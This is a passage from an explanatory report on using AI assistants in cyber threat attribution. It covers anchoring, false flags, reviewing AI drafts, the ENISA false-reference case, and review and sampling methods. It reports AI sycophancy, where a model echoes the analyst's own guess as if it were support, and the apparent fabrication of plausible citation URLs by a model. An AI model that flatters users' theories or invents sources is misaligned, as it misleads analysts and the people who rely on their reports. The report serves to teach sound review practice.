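They treat the victim's industry as incidental, whereas Unit 42 counts targeting as evidence. Suppose the analyst changed "freight company" to "hospital" and the assistant stopped naming the gang. Its original answer might still be right, because some gangs prefer certain industries. But she would learn that the suggestion depended on the industry, and could then check how strong the gang's preference is.

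### Planted evidence and Olympic Destroyer

Attackers can plant a false flag, which is evidence that points to somebody else. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the Wi-Fi and official website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony in February 2018. No language-model assistant was involved, as ChatGPT was released almost five years later.

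Researchers soon found similarities to malware from several countries, and some of the strongest pointed to Lazarus. Programs often contain a hidden record, called a Rich header, of the tools used to build them. The security company Kaspersky found that the Rich header in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the one in earlier Lazarus malware.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the record with the code around it and found that it described an older set of programming tools than the one that had produced the file. They concluded that somebody had copied the header from Lazarus's malware to mislead investigators. In October 2020 the US Justice Department blamed Russia rather than North Korea, charging six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. No court has tested those charges.

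The possibility of forgery can make a trace much weaker evidence of who carried out an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trace appears in 90% of a group's attacks and by chance in 1% of everyone else's. The trace is then 90 times as likely to appear if the group is responsible, so finding it raises a prior probability of 30% to 97%. If one in ten other attackers would plant the trace on purpose, it appears in about 11% of their attacks. The ratio drops to about eight, and finding the trace raises the probability to only 78%. A trace is more useful to a forger when a public report ties it more exclusively to one group.

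Someone had to examine the file to spot the forgery, and an assistant that reads only published reports cannot do that. It could also retrieve an early article that names the wrong country and miss the later correction. Models do poorly even when asked to detect false flags. GPT-5 had the best score in Meng and colleagues' tests, an F1 of 0.68. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The technique of changing incidental details raised GPT-5's score to 0.77. AI companies have released stronger models since, but attackers can use those too. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that AI agents can imitate known groups' documented behaviour closely enough to pass for them.

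### Agreement with the analyst's own guess

The first suggestion may come from the analyst. If she types "I think this was the extortion gang. Does the evidence support that?", the assistant receives her theory along with the evidence. Models tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

Two studies show related effects, although neither tested attribution. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored simulated defenders of computer networks. When researchers relabelled a poor defender "optimal defender" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, it often scored higher than the defender that really was optimal. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that models' numerical answers shift towards a value in the prompt, much as people's did in the wheel experiment. The paper adds that this doesn't mean models and people share the same mental process.

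If the same thing happens with attribution, the assistant's reply will seem to support the analyst's guess when it only repeats it. She began at 63%, told the assistant that she suspected the gang and received a confident paragraph in reply. Treating that paragraph as a second source would be worse than ordinary double counting, because it repeats her opinion as well as her evidence. A weight of about 0.5 would also be harder to justify, since that rule assumes independent advice.

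The analyst can remove the most obvious cue by asking a neutral question, such as which groups have used servers in this range and what evidence ties each group to it. Other cues can remain, though. If her previous ten questions were about the gang's history, her theory is already in the conversation.

### What researchers have tested on people

No published experiment seems to have asked threat intelligence analysts to judge an intrusion, shown them a model's attribution and then asked them to judge it again. The claim that a suggested name would pull their judgement is therefore an inference from the experiments with the wheel, the pathologists and the West Point cadets. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues followed this sequence, but the cadets chose between two answers within seconds, while an attribution has many possible answers and leaves time for more research.

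In an experiment with security alerts, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counted how often participants changed their first judgement of an alert after reading an AI system's explanation. This measure suits alerts, which are either real or false. In attribution, it would miss an analyst who still named the same attacker but went from 55% to 85% confident, even though she would now write "very likely" in her report.

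The closest study of professionals at work is *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), in which Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency. These analysts work out which sexual offences the same person may have committed. They look for behaviour that is both consistent across crimes and distinctive, and threat intelligence analysts need the same two properties to link intrusions.

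The analysts used a machine-learning tool that compared one offence with a database and listed the 20 most likely matches. For each match it showed a probability and the contribution of five features: the offender's methods, location, date, time of day and the victim's age. A separate grid showed which behaviours the crimes had in common but made no prediction. Over 16 sessions, Woodhams and colleagues tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks, took notes and gave them questionnaires. The analysts relied on the predictions selectively and often checked them against the behavioural evidence.

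This is encouraging, because it shows specialists treating a ranked suggestion as a lead to investigate. It doesn't show that they escaped anchoring, because they gave no estimate before seeing the list that could be used to measure how far it moved them. The study's design also ensured that every list contained at least one crime that really was linked, although neither the analysts nor the researchers running the sessions knew this. The study therefore can't show what happens when the right answer is missing. The six analysts were volunteers, and people may check more carefully with two researchers in the room and an eye-tracker recording them. The tool also presented its results as probabilities and coloured cells, which may be less persuasive than a well-written paragraph.

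Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an opinion article in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2026), that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. She also expects AI to steer analysts towards mainstream interpretations and so reduce dissent. She presents no data, but such convergence would be a particular problem in attribution. If several companies' analysts ask similar models about the same intrusion and get the name of the same well-known group, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

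### Using an assistant to widen the field

An assistant can also suggest explanations that the analyst hasn't considered. She may know two gangs that attack freight companies, while the model was trained on reports about hundreds of groups. By asking "Who else could have done this, and what would distinguish them?", she can use that breadth without asking the model to pick a culprit. When sources disagree, Meng and colleagues similarly recommend a ranked list of hypotheses with the uncertainty stated.

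*AURA* (2025) describes an AI system for attribution and tests both whether the system's first choice is right and whether the right group is among its two most plausible choices. The second test is included because attackers deceive investigators and several groups may behave alike, and analysts have the same reasons to ask for more than one name.

Even a longer list may leave out the right group. An analyst who sees three named groups may divide all of her probability among them, say 50%, 30% and 20%, which leaves no chance that anyone else was responsible. The list may also be less varied than it looks, because the model can fill it with other well-documented groups.

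A larger experiment supports the idea that AI advice can reduce bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to four groups. One group had no AI help, one could click for advice, one saw advice automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The participants worked through four scenarios, one of which tested anchoring. The effect depended on how the AI presented its advice and on which bias was involved. The participants were members of the public and the scenarios were designed to trigger known biases, so the results don't show how much AI advice would help an analyst.

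Some designers go further and leave out the recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant for investigating security alerts. In its user study, the assistant presented evidence for and against each possible type of attack without choosing one. Singh and colleagues recommended the same approach after studying eSentire's log. A common alternative is to delay the recommendation until the user has thought about the problem. This can reduce over-reliance, but the paper warns that experienced analysts who already distrust AI may then ignore good advice.

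Listing the evidence for and against each group would suit attribution well, provided that the list also allows for an attacker outside those groups. At the freight company, the best explanation might be that an unknown criminal rented the malware and bought a list of email addresses. That person has no name and no profile in ATT&CK, so a model that looks for the closest match has no entry to match them to. The analyst has to add "someone not on this list" as an option herself.

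## How teams check what an assistant produces

The freight company's analyst now has a four-page draft that an assistant wrote from the sandbox report, the server logs and a dozen vendor articles. Before the draft goes to the head of security, she has to work out which sentences she can defend.

### Reviewing one draft

She starts with the references because they are quick to check. She opens each cited page and looks for the statement the draft attributes to it. One link leads to an error page. Another opens an article about the right malware, but the article says several gangs rent it and the draft mentions only one. A program could have found the dead link, but somebody had to read the article to notice the mismatch.

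The analyst next uses software to search the original evidence for every indicator in the draft, because a person comparing two 64-character hashes by eye can easily overlook one wrong character. An exact match proves only that the assistant copied the string correctly. For example, the hash of PowerShell would match if it appeared in the evidence, but it doesn't belong on a list of things to block. She also searches for indicators in the evidence that the draft leaves out.

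The analyst looks up each ATT&CK number and compares MITRE's description with the logs. The assistant's draft labels the database break-in T1190. She changes it to T1210 because the attack on the server came from inside the network, and she writes her reason beside the label so that a colleague can challenge it.

The draft also contains the sentence "The gang breached the database server on 3 May and will return." The logs support the breach and its date, but the gang's name is an attribution and the return is a forecast. She moves the attribution into its own sentence with a confidence level, and the forecast into another with a likelihood. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the annual threat report of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses terms such as "likely" to distinguish the agency's own assessments from what other sources reported. An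 assistant can blur this distinction by adding "likely" to a sentence for style.

None of these checks would reveal that the draft leaves out the earlier intrusion, which used a stolen password. To find an omission, she has to start from the evidence, so she picks several stretches of the booking system's logs herself and checks whether the draft accounts for what happened in them.

A second analyst then reads the report alongside the evidence and approves it or sends it back. The team files the prompts, the assistant's original draft, the documents it retrieved, the product's name and the date. Without the original draft, nobody could later tell whether a wrong sentence came from the assistant or the analyst who edited it.

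### What teams do and what they recommend

Few teams seem to do all of this. The most detailed account of actual practice comes from Thurner and colleagues, who interviewed 25 SOC staff and recorded whether each person had used a safeguard or was only proposing it.

| Safeguard | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Experienced colleagues check the output by hand | In use |
| A policy limits what staff may enter and bans uncontrolled AI output | In use |
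| Each customer's data stays on a separate server | In use |
| Analysts give the model small, specific tasks | In use |
| Two people must approve (the "four-eyes" rule) | In use for incident response playbooks; proposed for AI output |
| Grounding in retrieved data | Proposed in almost every interview; one participant used it |
| A second model checks the first | Proposed |
| Regular awareness training and automated validation | Proposed |
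| Further training of the model on the team's own data | Proposed; nobody had done it |

SOCs already had most of the safeguards now in use. Teams separated customers' data before they had language models, and senior analysts have always read juniors' work. Most of the proposed safeguards need money, data or machine-learning expertise.

The figure for grounding may be too low, because analysts who use Security Copilot get grounding as part of the product and may not think of it as a safeguard. But the clearest example of grounding in the interviews was an assistant for training new staff, which has little to do with checking a threat report.

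People can also work around a formal safeguard, so claims that experienced colleagues check the output deserve caution. Almost all participants considered data leaks easy to prevent by hosting models on the company's own machines, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs. One security chief said that employees had forwarded data to private email accounts so they could enter it into ChatGPT.

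### False references in ENISA's reports

Clicking on the cited sources is the easiest check, and a case from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows what can happen when a team skips it. In January 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that two threat reports ENISA had published in October and November 2025 cited sources that didn't exist. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* summarises the findings. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, grew suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive to them. When they clicked on the sources, many links didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong.

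Christian Dietrich, a professor at the university, reviewed the reports with fellow researcher Raphael Springer, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*. The report with the 26 wrong footnotes was almost certainly *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*. In a post about the story, hatr, who spoke to one of the researchers, writes that 5% of the links in that edition led to missing pages.

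Websites move and delete pages, so a dead link may once have worked. The researchers found better evidence of fabrication in the wording of the links. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name APT29. Other companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A language model can easily combine Microsoft's web address with another company's name for the group, producing a link to a page that never existed, which nobody could have copied from a browser.

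ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It blamed human error and told *Der Spiegel* that AI had been used for "minor editorial revisions". The reports hadn't disclosed any use of AI. In the corrected edition, Boutemeur and colleagues list "References edited" in December 2025 and again in January 2026, without giving a reason. The December entry suggests that the agency knew about at least some of the errors before the article appeared.

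The wrong references and the use of AI are therefore well established, while the claim that a model invented the references is a strong inference. This fits the agency's explanation, because a model that polishes a paragraph rewrites all of it, including any web addresses, and can replace a real address with a plausible but wrong one. The heise online account doesn't identify any attack that ENISA described wrongly.

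The references still mattered a great deal in this report because ENISA made no attributions of its own. Wherever the report connects an attack with a country, it cites a national authority or a security company in a footnote. If readers can't find the cited source, they can't tell who made the attribution or on what evidence.

Opening the links would have shown which ones were dead. "All it would have taken was one click," Dietrich said. Software could have tested all 492 addresses in minutes, but a person would still have needed to read the pages that opened.

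The methodology that ENISA (2025) published two months before the report lists accuracy as critical and has analysts score the quality of their sources. The report also credits three networks of outside experts with feedback and validation, and several transport and finance bodies with comments. These reviewers presumably read for substance and assumed that somebody else had checked the footnotes.

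### Rules on labels, sources and restricted data

ENISA adopted an AI policy in April 2026, three months after the story. The public version, ENISA (2026), doesn't mention the false references, but several of its rules would have applied to them. A person must verify every public report before publication, including its references and footnotes. Staff must always acknowledge their use of AI and, where applicable, keep their prompts. They may not copy AI output directly into a public document, even if they used the tool only for proofreading or translation.

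The policy also allows staff to use AI to help with first drafts or to structure parts of a public document, but not to draft significant portions. They may use it to collect public data, as long as it isn't their only method of analysis. Contractors and outside experts in the agency's working groups must follow the same rules.

The hardest rules for threat intelligence analysts to follow may be those on what they can enter into an assistant. Analysts share much of their evidence under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. TLP:RED information is for the individual recipients only, and TLP:AMBER information is for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it. ENISA bars staff from entering information with either label into AI tools, with an exception for sensitive information in models that the European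 Commission runs internally.

Suppose the freight company adopted the same rule but had no internal model. The two other freight companies would probably have shared their incidents as TLP:AMBER, so the analyst couldn't give the assistant those incidents, which are the whole basis for her activity cluster. The assistant would draft a report about one isolated intrusion, and she would have to add the most important finding herself. The rule protects the other victims, but she needs to remember what the assistant hasn't seen.

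Copyright could be a problem too. Under ENISA's policy, staff need a licence or permission to enter copyrighted work into an AI tool, but they can freely use publicly available documents. A vendor's public blog is usually both copyrighted and publicly available. A team that wants its assistant to summarise vendors' reports should check its subscription terms first.

A company that buys threat intelligence could also use its contracts to require disclosure of AI use. Scroll.in describes a government that changed its tender documents after the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct a report's citations. Bidders now have to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". The freight company's head of security would learn more from a sentence about which parts the assistant drafted and what the analyst checked than from a label saying only that somebody used AI.

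### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of the errors in a draft. If they work independently, the share that gets past both is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

Independent reviews are hard to achieve, however. The second reviewer may see a senior colleague's approval and only skim the report. Even reviewers who never speak to each other tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, each catches 70% overall. The share that both miss is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.55², or about 15%, compared with 9% if all errors were equally hard to catch.

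| What the second reviewer does | Errors that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Catches 70%, independently of the first | 9 |
| Catches 70%, but finds the same errors hard | 15 |
| Checks half of the reports and approves the rest unread | About 20 |
| Approves whatever the first reviewer approved | 30 |

Giving the reviewers different jobs should help. One could check references and indicators while the other reads the evidence before reading the draft, then looks for omissions. At ENISA, an intern would have found 26 errors by opening links. Another expert reading for substance would probably have added little.

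When two reviewers check the same things, they should record their findings separately, because the overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many errors both have missed. If each finds 14 errors and ten are the same, the draft probably contains about 20 (14 × 14 ÷ 10). Together they have found 18 different errors, so about two remain. This estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, but it is better than assuming none are left.

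An analyst who works alone has to look for reviewers outside her team. At the freight company, a SOC colleague could check the indicators, and an analyst at one of the other freight companies might read the attribution if the sharing labels allow it.

### Recording a judgement first

An analyst can also protect her judgement by writing down her own view before she opens the assistant's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people recruited online, who chose ingredients to replace in pictures of meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that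 reduced over-reliance most, so the practice may be unpopular with analysts.

A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first didn't make the task take longer.

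Analysts who write down their own view first may therefore anchor on that view instead of on the assistant's answer. Doing so also doesn't fully protect them from the assistant's influence. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study had given their own estimates two weeks earlier and still abandoned some correct ones.

For an attribution, the analyst can reduce the risk by recording a probability instead of a name, along with what would change her mind. She can revise "40% that it was the gang; lower if other groups rented the malware in May" more easily than "It was the gang." The probability also gives her a first estimate, which she needs to measure how much the assistant has changed her view.

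### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item fits each explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

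Suppose an analyst compares two explanations, that the gang attacked the company or that somebody else rented its malware. The malware, the PowerShell script and the fake invoice fit both, so they don't help her choose, but an assistant's draft could easily present them as three reasons to blame the gang. If the gang normally demands payment within days and nobody has demanded anything for three weeks, that is evidence against the first explanation.

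Experiments have found little benefit from the method, though it is sensible in principle. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first theory, but only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports an experiment with 50 analysts that compared those who had just learned the method with those who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. In another analysis of this experiment, Dhami and colleagues found that the trained analysts didn't follow all of the method's steps.

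The experiment used a problem with a calculable answer, which most attributions lack, and it involved no AI suggestion. The method might still help an analyst who would otherwise consider only the name an assistant gave her, but nobody seems to have tested that.

Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. A small team can do a simple version of this. If the freight analyst gives the gang 60%, another known group 30% and an unknown attacker 30%, her figures add up to 120%, so she divides each by 1.2 to get 50%, 25% and 25%. If a colleague who hasn't seen her figures says 30%, 40% and 30%, the averages are 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%. The gang is still the leading candidate, but neither analyst should write that it was "likely" responsible.

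### A second model as checker

A second model can check an assistant's work cheaply and without getting tired. One participant in the Thurner interviews imagined an agent whose only job was to point out another agent's mistakes. The best evidence on this in security comes from Liu and Gao's code audits, which suggest that how a team sets up the check matters a great deal.

Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably improve its accuracy. The researchers' most successful instruction, to treat a tool's assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of code samples but failed in a repeat test on new samples. In an earlier trial on 30 pairs of faulty and repaired code, the model judged ten pairs correctly without extra information. With a checklist to work through, it got only five or six right, because it called more code safe after finishing the list. When asked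 to reconsider its answers, it got nine right and raised several new false alarms.

Checking each assurance separately worked better. The researchers asked a model to compare each one with the code, then showed the refuted assurances to the model doing the audit. In a test on 300 new pairs with false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.002), and it did no harm when the information was true. With another model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

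The freight analyst could do something similar by giving a model, in a fresh conversation, one sentence from the draft and the page it cites, and asking whether the page supports the sentence. The model wouldn't see the rest of the draft, so a persuasive argument elsewhere couldn't influence its answer. This should work for references and copied facts, but threat reports are much less precise than code, and nobody seems to have measured how much the method helps with them.

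A model can't check an attribution this way because no single page contains the answer, and a second model naming the same gang isn't new evidence. The same data-handling rules apply to the checking model as to the first one.

### Sampling and working in parallel

A team that can't review every output thoroughly can review a random sample. If each output has the same chance of containing an error, and the reviewer would notice it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

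1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ

If 5% of an assistant's outputs contain an error, a random sample of 59 has just over a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. At an error rate of 1%, the team would need to sample 299 outputs for the same chance. Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 70% of them, the team would need to sample 85 outputs instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one at a 5% error rate.

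Close to 5% of ENISA's 492 footnotes were wrong. Anyone who had opened 59 of them at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one error, and one invented source should have been enough to make the team check the rest.

A clean sample of 59 reports is reasonable evidence that the assistant's error rate is below 5%, but not proof that it is zero. A rate just under 5% may be fine for summaries but is a poor guarantee for a list of addresses that a customer will block automatically. An analyst who produces two reports a week needs more than six months to collect 59, and the vendor may change the model in the meantime. She could sample individual claims instead, taking a few from each of many reports because errors in the same report often have the same cause.

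When reviewers sample finished reports, the assistant's draft can still influence them. Parallel work avoids this by having a person and the assistant investigate the same question separately, after which the team compares the results. Microsoft's phishing trial didn't test parallel work, but analysts who couldn't see the agent's verdict caught far more of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared than analysts who could.

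The obvious disadvantage of parallel work is that it takes at least as long as working by hand. It makes most sense during a new product's first few weeks, for occasional cases after that, and for any attribution that will lead to an expensive decision. When the analyst and the assistant disagree, the team knows where to look, but the assistant isn't necessarily wrong, since the analyst may have overlooked something.

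### Who answers for the judgement

A security chief asked Thurner and colleagues who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO? The vendor?" The chief expected that if attackers encrypted a customer's systems, the customer would want accountability and would not care about the technology.

ENISA took responsibility as an institution, but little is publicly known about the consequences. Its Management Board reviewed the agency's performance in ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (June 2026). The board's 24-point assessment doesn't mention the false references. The board found that internal controls help to ensure the quality of the agency's reporting, and the four rule breaches it considered material all concern money. The assessment covers 2025 and the news broke in January 2026, which may partly explain the omission, although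 the agency had first corrected the references in December 2025.

A threat report needs a named person who can explain its judgements without asking the assistant. At the freight company, that person is the analyst. If the head of security asks why she blames the gang, she has to explain her own reasoning and can't just say that the assistant found the conclusion consistent.

Her position is harder when an agent has done the investigation. Suppose it runs 60 searches in 20 minutes and returns three pages. Somebody who reads the pages and clicks "approve" has confirmed that the report is plausible. They haven't confirmed that the agent searched the right databases, or that it looked for any attacker other than the gang. The head of security will probably assume that the approval covers all of this, so the report should state what it does cover:

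"An AI agent chose and ran the searches. I checked every indicator and reference, and I repeated the searches the attribution depends on. The attribution is my own judgement."

An analyst can sign off on an agent's investigation only if she has time to check it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. An analyst with ten minutes to approve an investigation is in that position. The manager who set that limit, or who set up the tool to email its reports directly to customers, is also responsible for the result. If the analyst can't repeat the searches behind an attribution to a gang, she should remove the gang's name and report only the activity cluster.
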